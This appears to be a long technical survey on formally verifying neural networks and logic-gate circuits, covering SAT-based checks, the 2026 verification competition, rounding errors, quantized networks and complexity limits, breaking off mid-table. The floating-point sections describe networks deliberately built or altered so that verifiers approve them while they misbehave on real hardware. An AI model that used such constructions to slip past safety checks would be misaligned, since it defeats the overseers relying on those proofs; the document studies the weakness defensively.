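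Benamira and colleagues' networks are faster to verify in every setting only when compared with Jia and Rinard's large binarized networks, though they also claim this for binarized networks in general. On MNIST with strong noise, the small binarized network comes within 0.2 points of the truth table network's verified accuracy and takes less than a quarter of the time to verify.

A faster solver would hardly help with networks trained this way, because solving takes very little of the time in these comparisons. Benamira and colleagues tried nine SAT solvers on MNIST with strong noise, and the average solving time ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0033 seconds. The complete check took 0.065 seconds, so most of it presumably went into building the formula. For Jia and Rinard's large network, building the formula took 0.114 seconds and solving it took 0.004.

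### Checked proofs and counts of counterexamples

None of these speedups came with proofs that an independent program had checked. MiniSatCS reasons about counts directly, and standard proof formats cannot record such steps. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver with similar counting rules, a proof format that includes them, and a formally verified checker.

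They tested it on 960 questions about whether flipping a limited number of input bits could change a binarized network's output. In 835 cases it could. The other 125 needed proofs, and each tool had 500 seconds:

| Solver | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL, using clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat, using arithmetic on counts | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' solver | 125 | 124 |

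RoundingSat solved almost every problem, but the checker ran out of time on nearly half of RoundingSat's proofs. Building the checker also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output was 0, the solver reversed the meaning of the neuron's inputs but did not update its record of which inputs to watch, so it drew false conclusions. This bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

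Since 87 percent of the questions had a counterexample, knowing that one exists is often uninformative. Yang and colleagues also estimated how many there are. Their program adds random XOR conditions, each of which excludes about half of the remaining counterexamples, until few enough are left to list. If 20 are left after 30 conditions, the original number was about $20 \times 2^{30}$. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with at least 80 percent probability. The program produced checked estimates for 86 percent of the questions within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method.

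Counting the bad inputs near an image lets a developer distinguish a network with a few of them from one with billions. But the count treats every bit pattern as equally likely, which may not match the errors a camera makes or the changes an attacker would choose.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

The newest results concern circuits that control a machine. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) used gradient descent to train controllers made of lookup tables. The controllers performed about as well as ordinary neural networks on five simulated movement tasks, including one with a humanoid body.

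A controller's safety depends on a sequence of decisions. A car may be at a safe distance from the one ahead but already moving too fast to stop. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore analyzed the controller together with equations for the machine's motion. The controller's input bits divide the possible states into cells, and the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier starts with boxes that contain all the initial states, looks up the action for each box, and calculates new boxes that contain every state the machine could reach next. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the steps calculated, and if the boxes also stop spreading, it is safe for all time.

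This method differs from SAT-based checking of a classifier and gives a different kind of guarantee. The controller's actions are exact, but the boxes are slightly too large, so the verifier may reject a safe controller, but it will not approve an unsafe one as long as the equations describe the machine correctly.

When a check fails, the program looks for different actions in a few cells, going back to earlier decisions if necessary. It then adds a small circuit that changes the controller's output only in those cells. Five cruise controllers needed such repairs. The verifier then proved that, from about 96 percent of the states in the tested range where braking could still prevent a crash, none of the repaired controllers would ever hit a car traveling ahead at constant speed. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average, and the added circuits contained about 211 six-input lookup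 tables. When the program was given in advance the states that made a crash unavoidable, the time fell to 2 seconds.

In another task, a simulated car had completed 1,000 test runs without entering an unsafe state, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed the action in 39 cells, and the controller then passed. The test runs almost never visited several of these cells. The analysis can't show whether the violation was a rare failure that the tests had missed or a result of the oversized boxes.

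The cruise control problem has only two changing quantities, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues say that the most important remaining challenge is scaling to systems with more dimensions.

### The results side by side

The table gives the main result from each study that measured solving time. "Solved" includes counterexamples as well as proofs unless it says otherwise.

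| Source | Model and size | Property | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narodytska and colleagues | Binarized, 500 hidden neurons | Local robustness, MNIST and variants | 18–80 s on average | 1,528 of 1,800 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Binarized, 300–3,000 hidden neurons | No image scores high for both of two classes | 1–41 min | 12 of 13 (2 proofs) |
| Jia and Rinard | Binarized, up to 7 layers | Local robustness, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 0.01–0.18 s on average | All |
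| Benamira and colleagues | Truth tables with 9 input bits | Local robustness, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 0.01–0.07 s on average | All |
| Kresse and colleagues, 2025 | Logic gates, 150–900 | Global fairness for gender, above a confidence threshold | 8-hour limit | 131 of 150 circuits |
| Yang and colleagues | Binarized, various sizes | Local robustness to flipped bits, with checked proofs | 500-second limit | 124 of 125 proofs |
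| Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026 | Lookup-table cruise controllers, 2 state variables | No collision, for all time | 2–19 s on average, with repair | 5 of 5 proofs, after repair |

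## What can be proved about ordinary neural networks

Almost all the results so far required researchers to train a special kind of model, but exact guarantees are also possible for ordinary neural networks. Complete verifiers for ordinary networks have existed since at least 2017, and the best one now settles more than nine tenths of the cases in the field's annual competition. The main weakness is that nearly all of these proofs are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the program that runs on the device rounds its calculations.

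### Splitting a network into linear pieces

Most of these verifiers were designed for ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and in either state its output is a linear function of its inputs. If we know the state of every neuron, the whole network is linear, and finding its largest output is a routine calculation.

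The running example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.2. A verifier starts with bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper bounds gives $y \le 3$, which is too weak. $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both reach their upper bounds at once, because $h_1 = 2$ requires both inputs to be 1 and $h_2 = 1$ requires $x_2$ to be 0.

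Better verifiers keep the bounds as functions of the inputs. For any *t* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*t*) is at most $(t+1)/2$, the straight line through its two endpoints. So

$$y \;\le\; (x_1 + x_2) + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5 \;\le\; 2.5.$$

This is still above 2.2, so the verifier splits the problem on the one neuron whose state is still undetermined. If $h_2$ is off, $y = x_1 + x_2$, and if it is on, $y = 2x_1$. Both are at most 2, so the property holds. If the property were instead that $y$ never exceeds 1.8, it would be false, and the verifier would have to find a counterexample such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where $y$ is 2.

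This method is called branch and bound. With *k* undecided neurons there are up to $2^k$ cases, but a good bound often settles many of them at once, before the verifier has split on every neuron. The method closely resembles SAT solving, since a split corresponds to a decision and bound propagation corresponds to unit propagation. One verifier, NeuralSAT, also adds clause learning.

### The 2026 competition

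The best evidence of how much can be proved about ordinary networks comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organizers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit.

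The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation and splitting on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and had no incorrect results. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which tries an attack and then bounds the network without splitting, settled 1,551, so nearly half the cases are easy.

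The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Safety filters for text | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
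| Traffic signs, binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of the largest network here but failed on more than a third of the cases for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The properties being checked matter at least as much as size. For example, some of the VGG16 cases allow only one pixel to change.

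I would not read much into the 94 percent. Almost a third of the cases come from the two tiny text filters, and without them the winner's share is 91 percent.

The people who propose benchmarks also choose the cases. For the transformers, they removed cases that simple bounds could prove and cases where an attack found a counterexample.

One set of figures is free of this selection. For a benchmark of six image networks trained to be easy to verify, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5 percent. On CIFAR-10, the best verified accuracy was 66.0% with a tolerance of 2/255 and 35.5% with a tolerance of 8/255. The truth table networks described earlier are far faster to check but reached only 32.3% and 21.1%. A developer who can wait can therefore now prove far more about how an ordinary network classifies photographs.

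### Wrong answers and a binarized benchmark

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect. Of the 1,135 incorrect answers, 955 came from Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often a tool declared a faulty network safe.

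They may also miss some false proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a wrong "proved" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The extra proofs may be a real advance, or some may be false. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, but the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs, which the SAT Competition already requires, as a longer-term goal.

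Two benchmarks address this weakness. One hides counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, and α,β-CROWN made its one mistake on it. The other turns random SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, so that the network can produce a certain output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Four tools got all 100 of these right.

The traffic sign benchmark is the competition's closest match to the circuits in this report. Its three networks are binarized, though two also contain some real-valued parameters. No tool proved any case. The winner found 36 counterexamples, vibecheck found 22, and a third tool, PyRAT, found one. Perhaps there was little to prove, since the nine remaining cases may also have counterexamples. Binarized neurons are probably also hard for these tools to handle, because a neuron whose output jumps from −1 to +1 is hard to enclose between straight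 lines. None of the three tools translates the network into clauses, so these results don't show how a SAT solver would do.

### Two inputs at once

Most competition cases cover only inputs near one given input. Until recently, verifiers could check global robustness only for tiny networks. Athavale and colleagues' confidence-based method handled up to about 15 ReLU neurons. In June 2026, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* raised the limit to 500 neurons in a wide network and 300 in a deep one (six layers of 50), with up to 561 inputs.

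The improvement comes from tracking the difference between the two runs through the network. In the two-neuron example, suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. Bounding the two runs separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so the bound on their difference is 2. Tracking the difference shows that each neuron's sum changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, so this bound is loose but still useful.

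This method is sound, but its loose bounds make it incomplete, unlike the SAT checks of Kresse and colleagues. Still, a network with 500 neurons is a much larger computation than their largest circuits, so it would now be hard to argue that global guarantees are possible only for circuits.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating point, $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$ gives 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ has no exact representation and rounds to $2^{53}$, while $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1$, which does the subtraction first, gives 1.

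Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove on paper. In exact arithmetic, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in their neurons, never decreases as *x* grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at 15 but 0.9374999 at about 15.000003.

Such errors are tiny, but they can make a robustness proof false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that exposed false proofs from two verifiers. The search targeted inputs almost exactly at the edge of the tolerance, where a tiny error decides the outcome.

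In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The networks it certifies do round, however, and Murray found false certificates for all three networks tried. With normally trained weights, these occurred only at tolerances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At the usual tolerances, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

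Tampering with the weights can make the certificates wrong. Murray altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew enormously while their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier still approved most MNIST images, but for 24 of the approved images, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10 this happened for 370 images, or 7.9 percent of those certified. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they are almost the same in exact arithmetic.

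In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another, depending on details such as numerical precision. Every verifier they tested missed the bad behavior in at least some of these networks. They also proved that the usual ways of bounding a network cannot be sound for all the orders in which a machine might do its additions. A sound check would require knowing the device's precision, rounding rule and order of operations, and many devices don't keep to one order.

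Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and several other well-known verifiers among those that assume real arithmetic throughout. If so, the winner's 1,982 proofs in 2026 all apply to idealized networks. This probably makes little practical difference for an honestly trained network, but it could make the proof worthless if the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

The competition has also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, the organizers accepted a counterexample that met the property's conditions to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it with an input just outside the allowed range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must be exactly within the allowed range, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample overrides any other tool's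 proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but other tools' proofs stand. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the organizers' run also rounds and a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

### Proofs that include the rounding

Murray's remedy extends a simple kind of check. Let $m_j(x)$ be the margin by which the winning class beats class *j* on input *x*. From the weights one can calculate a constant $L_j$ that limits how fast this margin changes as the input moves. If

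$$m_j(x) > L_j \, \varepsilon$$

for every other class *j*, no change of size *ε* can alter the winner. This holds in real arithmetic. To cover the actual program, Murray also calculates how far rounding could push the outputs, at *x* and everywhere within *ε* of it, and requires the margin to exceed $L_j\varepsilon$ by at least that much.

The table compares this method with the verifier ERAN, which also accounts for rounding. It gives verified accuracy first assuming exact arithmetic, then for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

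| Data | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The two tools measure tolerance differently, so the loss within each pair matters more than the difference between tools. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost anything. Murray's check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network. It is sound but incomplete, like ERAN's. It also assumes that the device rounds every operation separately in the standard way, which special-purpose chips may not do.

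A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network, like any other software. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and tested eight software verifiers on them. On average, a verifier returned the right verdict for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

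### A network written out in gates

Despite those discouraging results, a complete check of the real program must exist. A deployed network receives a fixed number of bits and performs a fixed list of additions, multiplications and comparisons on them. The processor carries out each operation with logic gates. If we write out all these gates in order, we get a loop-free Boolean circuit that produces the same output bits as the device, including any rounding. A Tseitin encoding turns the circuit into clauses, which a SAT solver can in principle solve. If the order of additions varies between runs, extra input bits can represent the order, which makes the circuit larger but still finite.

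Whether this is practical depends on the size of the circuit. A general multiplier for two 8-bit numbers needs 64 AND gates to multiply each pair of bits. In the usual layout, it then needs 48 full adders, which add three bits with five gates, and 8 half adders, which add two bits with two gates. The total is

$$64 + 48 \times 5 + 8 \times 2 = 320 \text{ gates}.$$

In a trained network, one of the two numbers being multiplied is a fixed weight, which saves many gates. Multiplying by 4 takes no gates, because it only moves each bit two places to the left. Multiplying by 6 means adding 4*x* and 2*x*, which takes one addition of about 45 gates. A typical 8-bit weight has four 1s, so it needs three additions, or about 135 gates. Adding the product to a 24-bit running total takes another 120. The total is roughly 250 gates per multiplication, or 250 million for a network that performs a million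 multiplications. That is about four times the size of the most accurate CIFAR-10 circuit described earlier, and far larger than anything Kresse and colleagues checked.

Floating-point arithmetic needs much larger circuits. By the same count, a general multiplier for the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit floating-point number has 3,264 gates, not including those for exponents or rounding. An image classifier can need more than a billion operations for one picture, so its circuit would have roughly a trillion gates. The number of parameters can understate the circuit's size, because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and the circuit needs separate gates for every use.

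### Checking quantized networks bit by bit

Many deployed networks are quantized, which means their weights and signals are small integers, often of 8 bits, instead of floating-point numbers. This lets them run on cheaper hardware and use less energy. Each neuron multiplies and adds integers, drops the lowest bits of the sum, and clips the result to a fixed range. The network's circuit is large but has far fewer than a trillion gates, and researchers have checked such networks exactly.

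Verifying a network before quantizing it is not safe, because a proof for one version does not carry over to another. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) gives an example with seven neurons. With one or three bits after the binary point, every input within 1 of 1.5 gets the same predicted class as 1.5. With two bits, the input 2.5 gets a different class, so robustness can be lost and regained as the number of bits increases.

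Their complete method encodes the integer arithmetic exactly and uses a solver for formulas about fixed-length strings of bits. On an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons and 6 to 10 bits, it found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. The solver finished when the formula added the terms in a balanced tree, but timed out on everything above 6 bits when the formula added them one after another. For a network that predicts students' mathematics grades, they also calculated the largest possible gap between the predicted grades of two students who differ only in gender. This gap grew as the number of bits fell.

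Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, made such checks much faster. Their 6-bit MNIST network has 52,650 parameters, or roughly ten million gates by the estimate above. At the smallest of four tolerances, their method settled all 99 cases, and at the largest it settled 54 of 97. The median time was 5 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for the earlier encoding with the same improved SAT solver.

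Most of the gain came from combining the SAT approach with bound propagation. Before calling the solver, the program calculates a range for each neuron's sum. If the sum can never be negative, for example, the formula can leave out the possibility that the neuron outputs 0. Without this simplification, the number of settled cases fell from 318 to 88. Reusing multiplications, such as getting 6*x* by shifting 3*x* one bit, hardly helped.

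### What the hardness theorem assumes

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than SAT. Verifying ReLU networks in real arithmetic is NP-complete, as SAT is. On its face, the theorem is therefore evidence that verifying networks exactly as they run, with quantized arithmetic, belongs to a harder class of problems than verifying their idealized versions in real arithmetic.

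The proof relies on very long numbers. A typical PSPACE problem asks whether a statement such as "for every *a* there is a *b* such that *a* XOR *b* is 1" is true. The proof represents each variable as a string with one bit per case. Here *a* becomes the constant string 01, and *b* becomes an unknown two-bit string. The XOR of the two strings must be 11, so *b* must be 10, and the statement is true. With 100 "for every" variables, the strings have $2^{100}$ bits. The network's description remains short because it gives the length as a number, and $2^{100}$ has only 101 binary digits.

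No device handles numbers of that length. The theorem also requires a property that applies logical operations to whole strings at once, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that the usual properties, which compare output scores, don't need such operations. For a network with 8-bit weights and signals, the circuit is only a constant factor larger than the list of operations, and finding a counterexample is an ordinary SAT problem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that verifying a real quantized network is in a harder complexity class than verifying a logic gate network.

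### A difference of cost

The same solver could provide exact guarantees for both trained circuits and ordinary networks, but ordinary networks would take far more computation, because a circuit's formula has thousands of clauses and an ordinary network's may have trillions. Verifiers for ordinary networks avoid that computation by assuming exact arithmetic, which is how they reach networks with 138 million parameters. Because of that assumption, they can't give a bit-exact guarantee about the computation the machine actually performs.

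In practice, the more important distinction is between integer and floating-point arithmetic. Integer sums and popcounts give the same result in any order, so a proof about a logic gate network, a fully binarized network or a quantized network holds on any machine that implements the network's arithmetic correctly. A proof about a floating-point network must either be specific to one machine or cover every way the machine might carry out the arithmetic. A developer who wants an exact guarantee can therefore keep an ordinary architecture if the network uses small integers and is small enough for the solver. Networks with tens of thousands of parameters have been large enough for useful results on handwritten digits.

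## Worst-case limits on checking circuits

All the solving times so far are for particular circuits. No known method is fast on every circuit, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. They base this expectation partly on theorems and partly on conjectures, one of which turned out to be false in October 2026.

### From formulas back to circuits

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this circuit violate this property?" is in NP, because a counterexample is a certificate and running the circuit on it is the check. (Global robustness takes two runs.)

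A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time program can convert instances of any other NP problem into instances of it. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. In 1971, SAT became the first problem known to be NP-complete.

The Tseitin encoding turns circuits into formulas, so checking a circuit is no harder than SAT. It is also no easier, because a CNF formula is already a circuit of NOT, OR and AND gates, and a counterexample to the property "the output is never 1" is exactly a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete.

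### Gates made of neurons

Each neuron in a binarized network can only add up signals and compare the sum with a constant. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, show that this is enough to build arbitrary gates. They represent true as +1 and false as −1, and a neuron outputs +1 if its sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

| Gate | The neuron's sum | Why it works |
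|---|---|---|
| NOT x | $-x$ | The sign flips |
| OR of three inputs | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 2$ | Negative only if all three are −1 |
| AND of *m* inputs | $y_1 + \dots + y_m - (m-1)$ | 1 if all are +1, and negative if any is −1 |

The alarm's 16 clauses, for example, become a network with seven inputs, 16 OR neurons and one AND neuron that subtracts 15. An OR of two inputs adds 1 instead of 2. The network outputs −1 on all 128 combinations of inputs because the clauses are unsatisfiable. The faulty alarm's 17 clauses give a network that outputs +1 on exactly one combination, with y off and every other input on.

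The number of neurons and connections grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, so a fast method for checking every binarized network would again give a fast method for SAT. But the theorem is about worst-case networks, and it doesn't imply that gradient descent produces them.

### A patch of one color

Goyal and Dutta also studied occlusion, in which a rectangular patch covers part of an image. If each covered pixel can take its own value, deciding whether some patch changes the predicted class is NP-complete. In the proof, the patch covers the whole image and each pixel represents one variable, false below 127.5 and true above.

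If all the covered pixels must have the same color, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. For a fixed patch position, each neuron in the first layer has a sum $mc + q$, where *c* is the color and *m* and *q* are constants. This sum changes sign at most once as *c* rises, so a first layer of 100 neurons has at most 100 switching points. Between neighboring switching points, the first layer's outputs stay the same, so the later layers' outputs do too.

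It is enough to run the network at each switching point and at one color in each gap, which takes at most 201 runs. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions, so the whole check takes at most 115,776 runs. (Goyal and Dutta use only the switching points and one color below them all. That can miss a gap if a neuron's sum falls as *c* rises.)

If all 25 pixels in the patch share one 8-bit color, one could try all 256 colors at each position. If the pixels vary independently, there are $256^{25}$ possible patches per position, or about $10^{60}$. The network is the same in both cases, but the property leaves 8 bits free per position in the first case and 200 in the second.

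### Why a proof can be so much longer than a counterexample

Proving a property is the complement of finding a counterexample, since it requires a certificate that none exists. Such problems form the class coNP. If every true property of every circuit had a short proof that a program could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, so they do not expect every true property to have a short proof. The proof about Pythagorean triples took up almost 200 terabytes, compared with three bits for the faulty alarm's counterexample.

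For the kind of proof that clause-learning solvers produce, we don't have to rely on what researchers believe. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. It takes a clause containing *x* and a clause containing ¬*x*, and combines everything else in them:

$$(A \vee x) \;\text{ and }\; (B \vee \neg x) \;\;\text{give}\;\; (A \vee B).$$

The solver analyzed the alarm's first conflict through a chain of these steps. CDCL derives every learned clause this way, so a run that ends in UNSAT amounts to a resolution proof. If every resolution proof of a formula is long, every such run is long too, however well the solver guesses.

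The standard hard example is the pigeonhole formula, which describes *n* + 1 pigeons in *n* holes with no two pigeons in the same hole. For three pigeons *a*, *b*, *c* and two holes, let a1 mean that pigeon *a* is in hole 1, and so on. Resolution can show in four steps that *b* is not in hole 1:

- (a1 ∨ a2) and (¬a1 ∨ ¬b1) give (a2 ∨ ¬b1).
- With (¬a2 ∨ ¬c2), this gives (¬b1 ∨ ¬c2).
- With (c1 ∨ c2), this gives (¬b1 ∨ c1).
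- With (¬b1 ∨ ¬c1), this gives (¬b1).

Four more steps exclude hole 2, and two more lead to the empty clause, for a total of ten. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Even with 100 holes, the formula has only 10,100 variables and about half a million clauses.

A person would just count the pigeons and the holes. But each clause in a resolution proof is only about particular pigeons in particular holes, so the proof ends up covering a huge number of arrangements.

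Haken's theorem rests on no unproved assumption. It would hold even if P equaled NP, because it is about one proof system and not about every possible algorithm. (Tseitin's paper of 1968 already contained a lower bound for a restricted form of resolution.)

The pigeonhole bound doesn't directly apply to logic gate networks, even though their final layer does a lot of counting. The sorting networks give the solver variables such as "at least three of these bits are 1", which the pigeonhole formula doesn't have.

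### Solver techniques that go beyond resolution

Adding suitable variables makes the pigeonhole proof short. Resolution that can define new variables is called extended resolution, and the DRAT format allows it. Choosing which variables to define is hard for a solver.

Some solvers, such as RoundingSat, work with inequalities instead of clauses. On the pigeonhole problem, such a solver can add up "each pigeon is in at least one hole" over the *n* + 1 pigeons to get at least *n* + 1 placements. Adding up "each hole has at most one pigeon" over the *n* holes gives at most *n* placements, a contradiction. In Yang and colleagues' tests on binarized networks, RoundingSat solved many more of the unsatisfiable problems than the clause-based CaDiCaL.

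Other solvers treat XORs as equations and add them together. Adding x XOR y = 1, y XOR z = 1 and x XOR z = 1 gives 0 = 1, because every variable appears twice and cancels out, so the three equations contradict each other. Resolution can take exponential time on large systems of this kind, but elimination, the method taught in school for ordinary linear equations, takes only polynomial time.

Solvers can also exploit symmetry. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver that has ruled out one arrangement can skip all the others that differ from it only by swapping pigeons. The 2026 competition winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, includes satsuma, a program for breaking symmetries.

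None of this removes the worst case. Some formulas require exponentially long proofs even when the proofs can reason with inequalities. Whether any formulas require them in extended resolution is unknown. Proving that no proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas would show that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Even if P and NP differ, the best algorithm for SAT might be only slightly slower than polynomial. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in time $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three literals, as in the gate clauses of the Tseitin encoding.

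ETH became a standard assumption, and hundreds of papers derived lower bounds from it. For instance, the gadget networks of Goyal and Dutta are about as large as the formulas they come from, so one could argue from ETH that any method that checks every binarized network must sometimes take exponential time. Such arguments no longer hold, because ETH is false.

Models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its model's refutation on October 26. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments instead of only looking for one. The companies checked their results in Lean, and Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, though for a slightly weaker bound.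 *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page self-contained proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later.

The new bound for 3-SAT is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent divided by *n* tends to zero, so the bound eventually falls below $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$, but extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the *O* were 1 and logarithms were base 2, $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ would be 0.97 for a million variables, so the exponent would be only 3 percent smaller than for exhaustive search. A branching algorithm from 1985, which Cook mentions, takes about $2^{0.694n}$ steps. The new bound would fall below that at around $2^{86}$ variables, and the real constants are much larger than 1.

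### Where the square root comes from

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains the method as computing one large sum. The sum is defined on *K* nodes, each connected to every other, with a string of bits on each connection. Every node has a table with a number for each combination of bits on its connections. Each choice of all the bits contributes one term to the sum, the product of the matching table entries. If the tables encode the formula, the total is the number of satisfying assignments.

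Exhaustive search takes $2^S$ steps for *S* bits. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the conditions that tie the nodes together as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the result. Each level of recursion squares *K*, the number of nodes the algorithm needs, and multiplies the exponent by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. Squaring *K* doubles $\log K$, so the exponent falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$.

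To beat the best known algorithms on general 3-SAT, the exponent per bit has to fall from 1 to around 0.0001, which takes about 27 levels. Each level squares the number of nodes, so 27 levels raise the initial number to a power of about 134 million, and no formula that anyone could store is large enough for that.

This algorithm also avoids a proven limit of CDCL. In 1988 Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses almost always need resolution proofs whose length is exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithms solve these formulas in subexponential time, so they must use more than resolution. A solver that relies on clause learning alone still takes exponential time on them.

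### How large a formula has to be

Szeider calculated the formula size at which OpenAI's algorithms stop being an exhaustive search. The paper contains one version in the main text and a faster one in Appendix D. The faster one tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

Majdoddin calculated the threshold at which the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best known algorithms, then lowered that threshold by choosing smaller groups at each level, tightening constants and using a better method for the smallest subproblems. Majdoddin did this work with Claude models within days of the announcement.

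| Algorithm | Threshold as published | After Majdoddin's changes |
|---|---|---|
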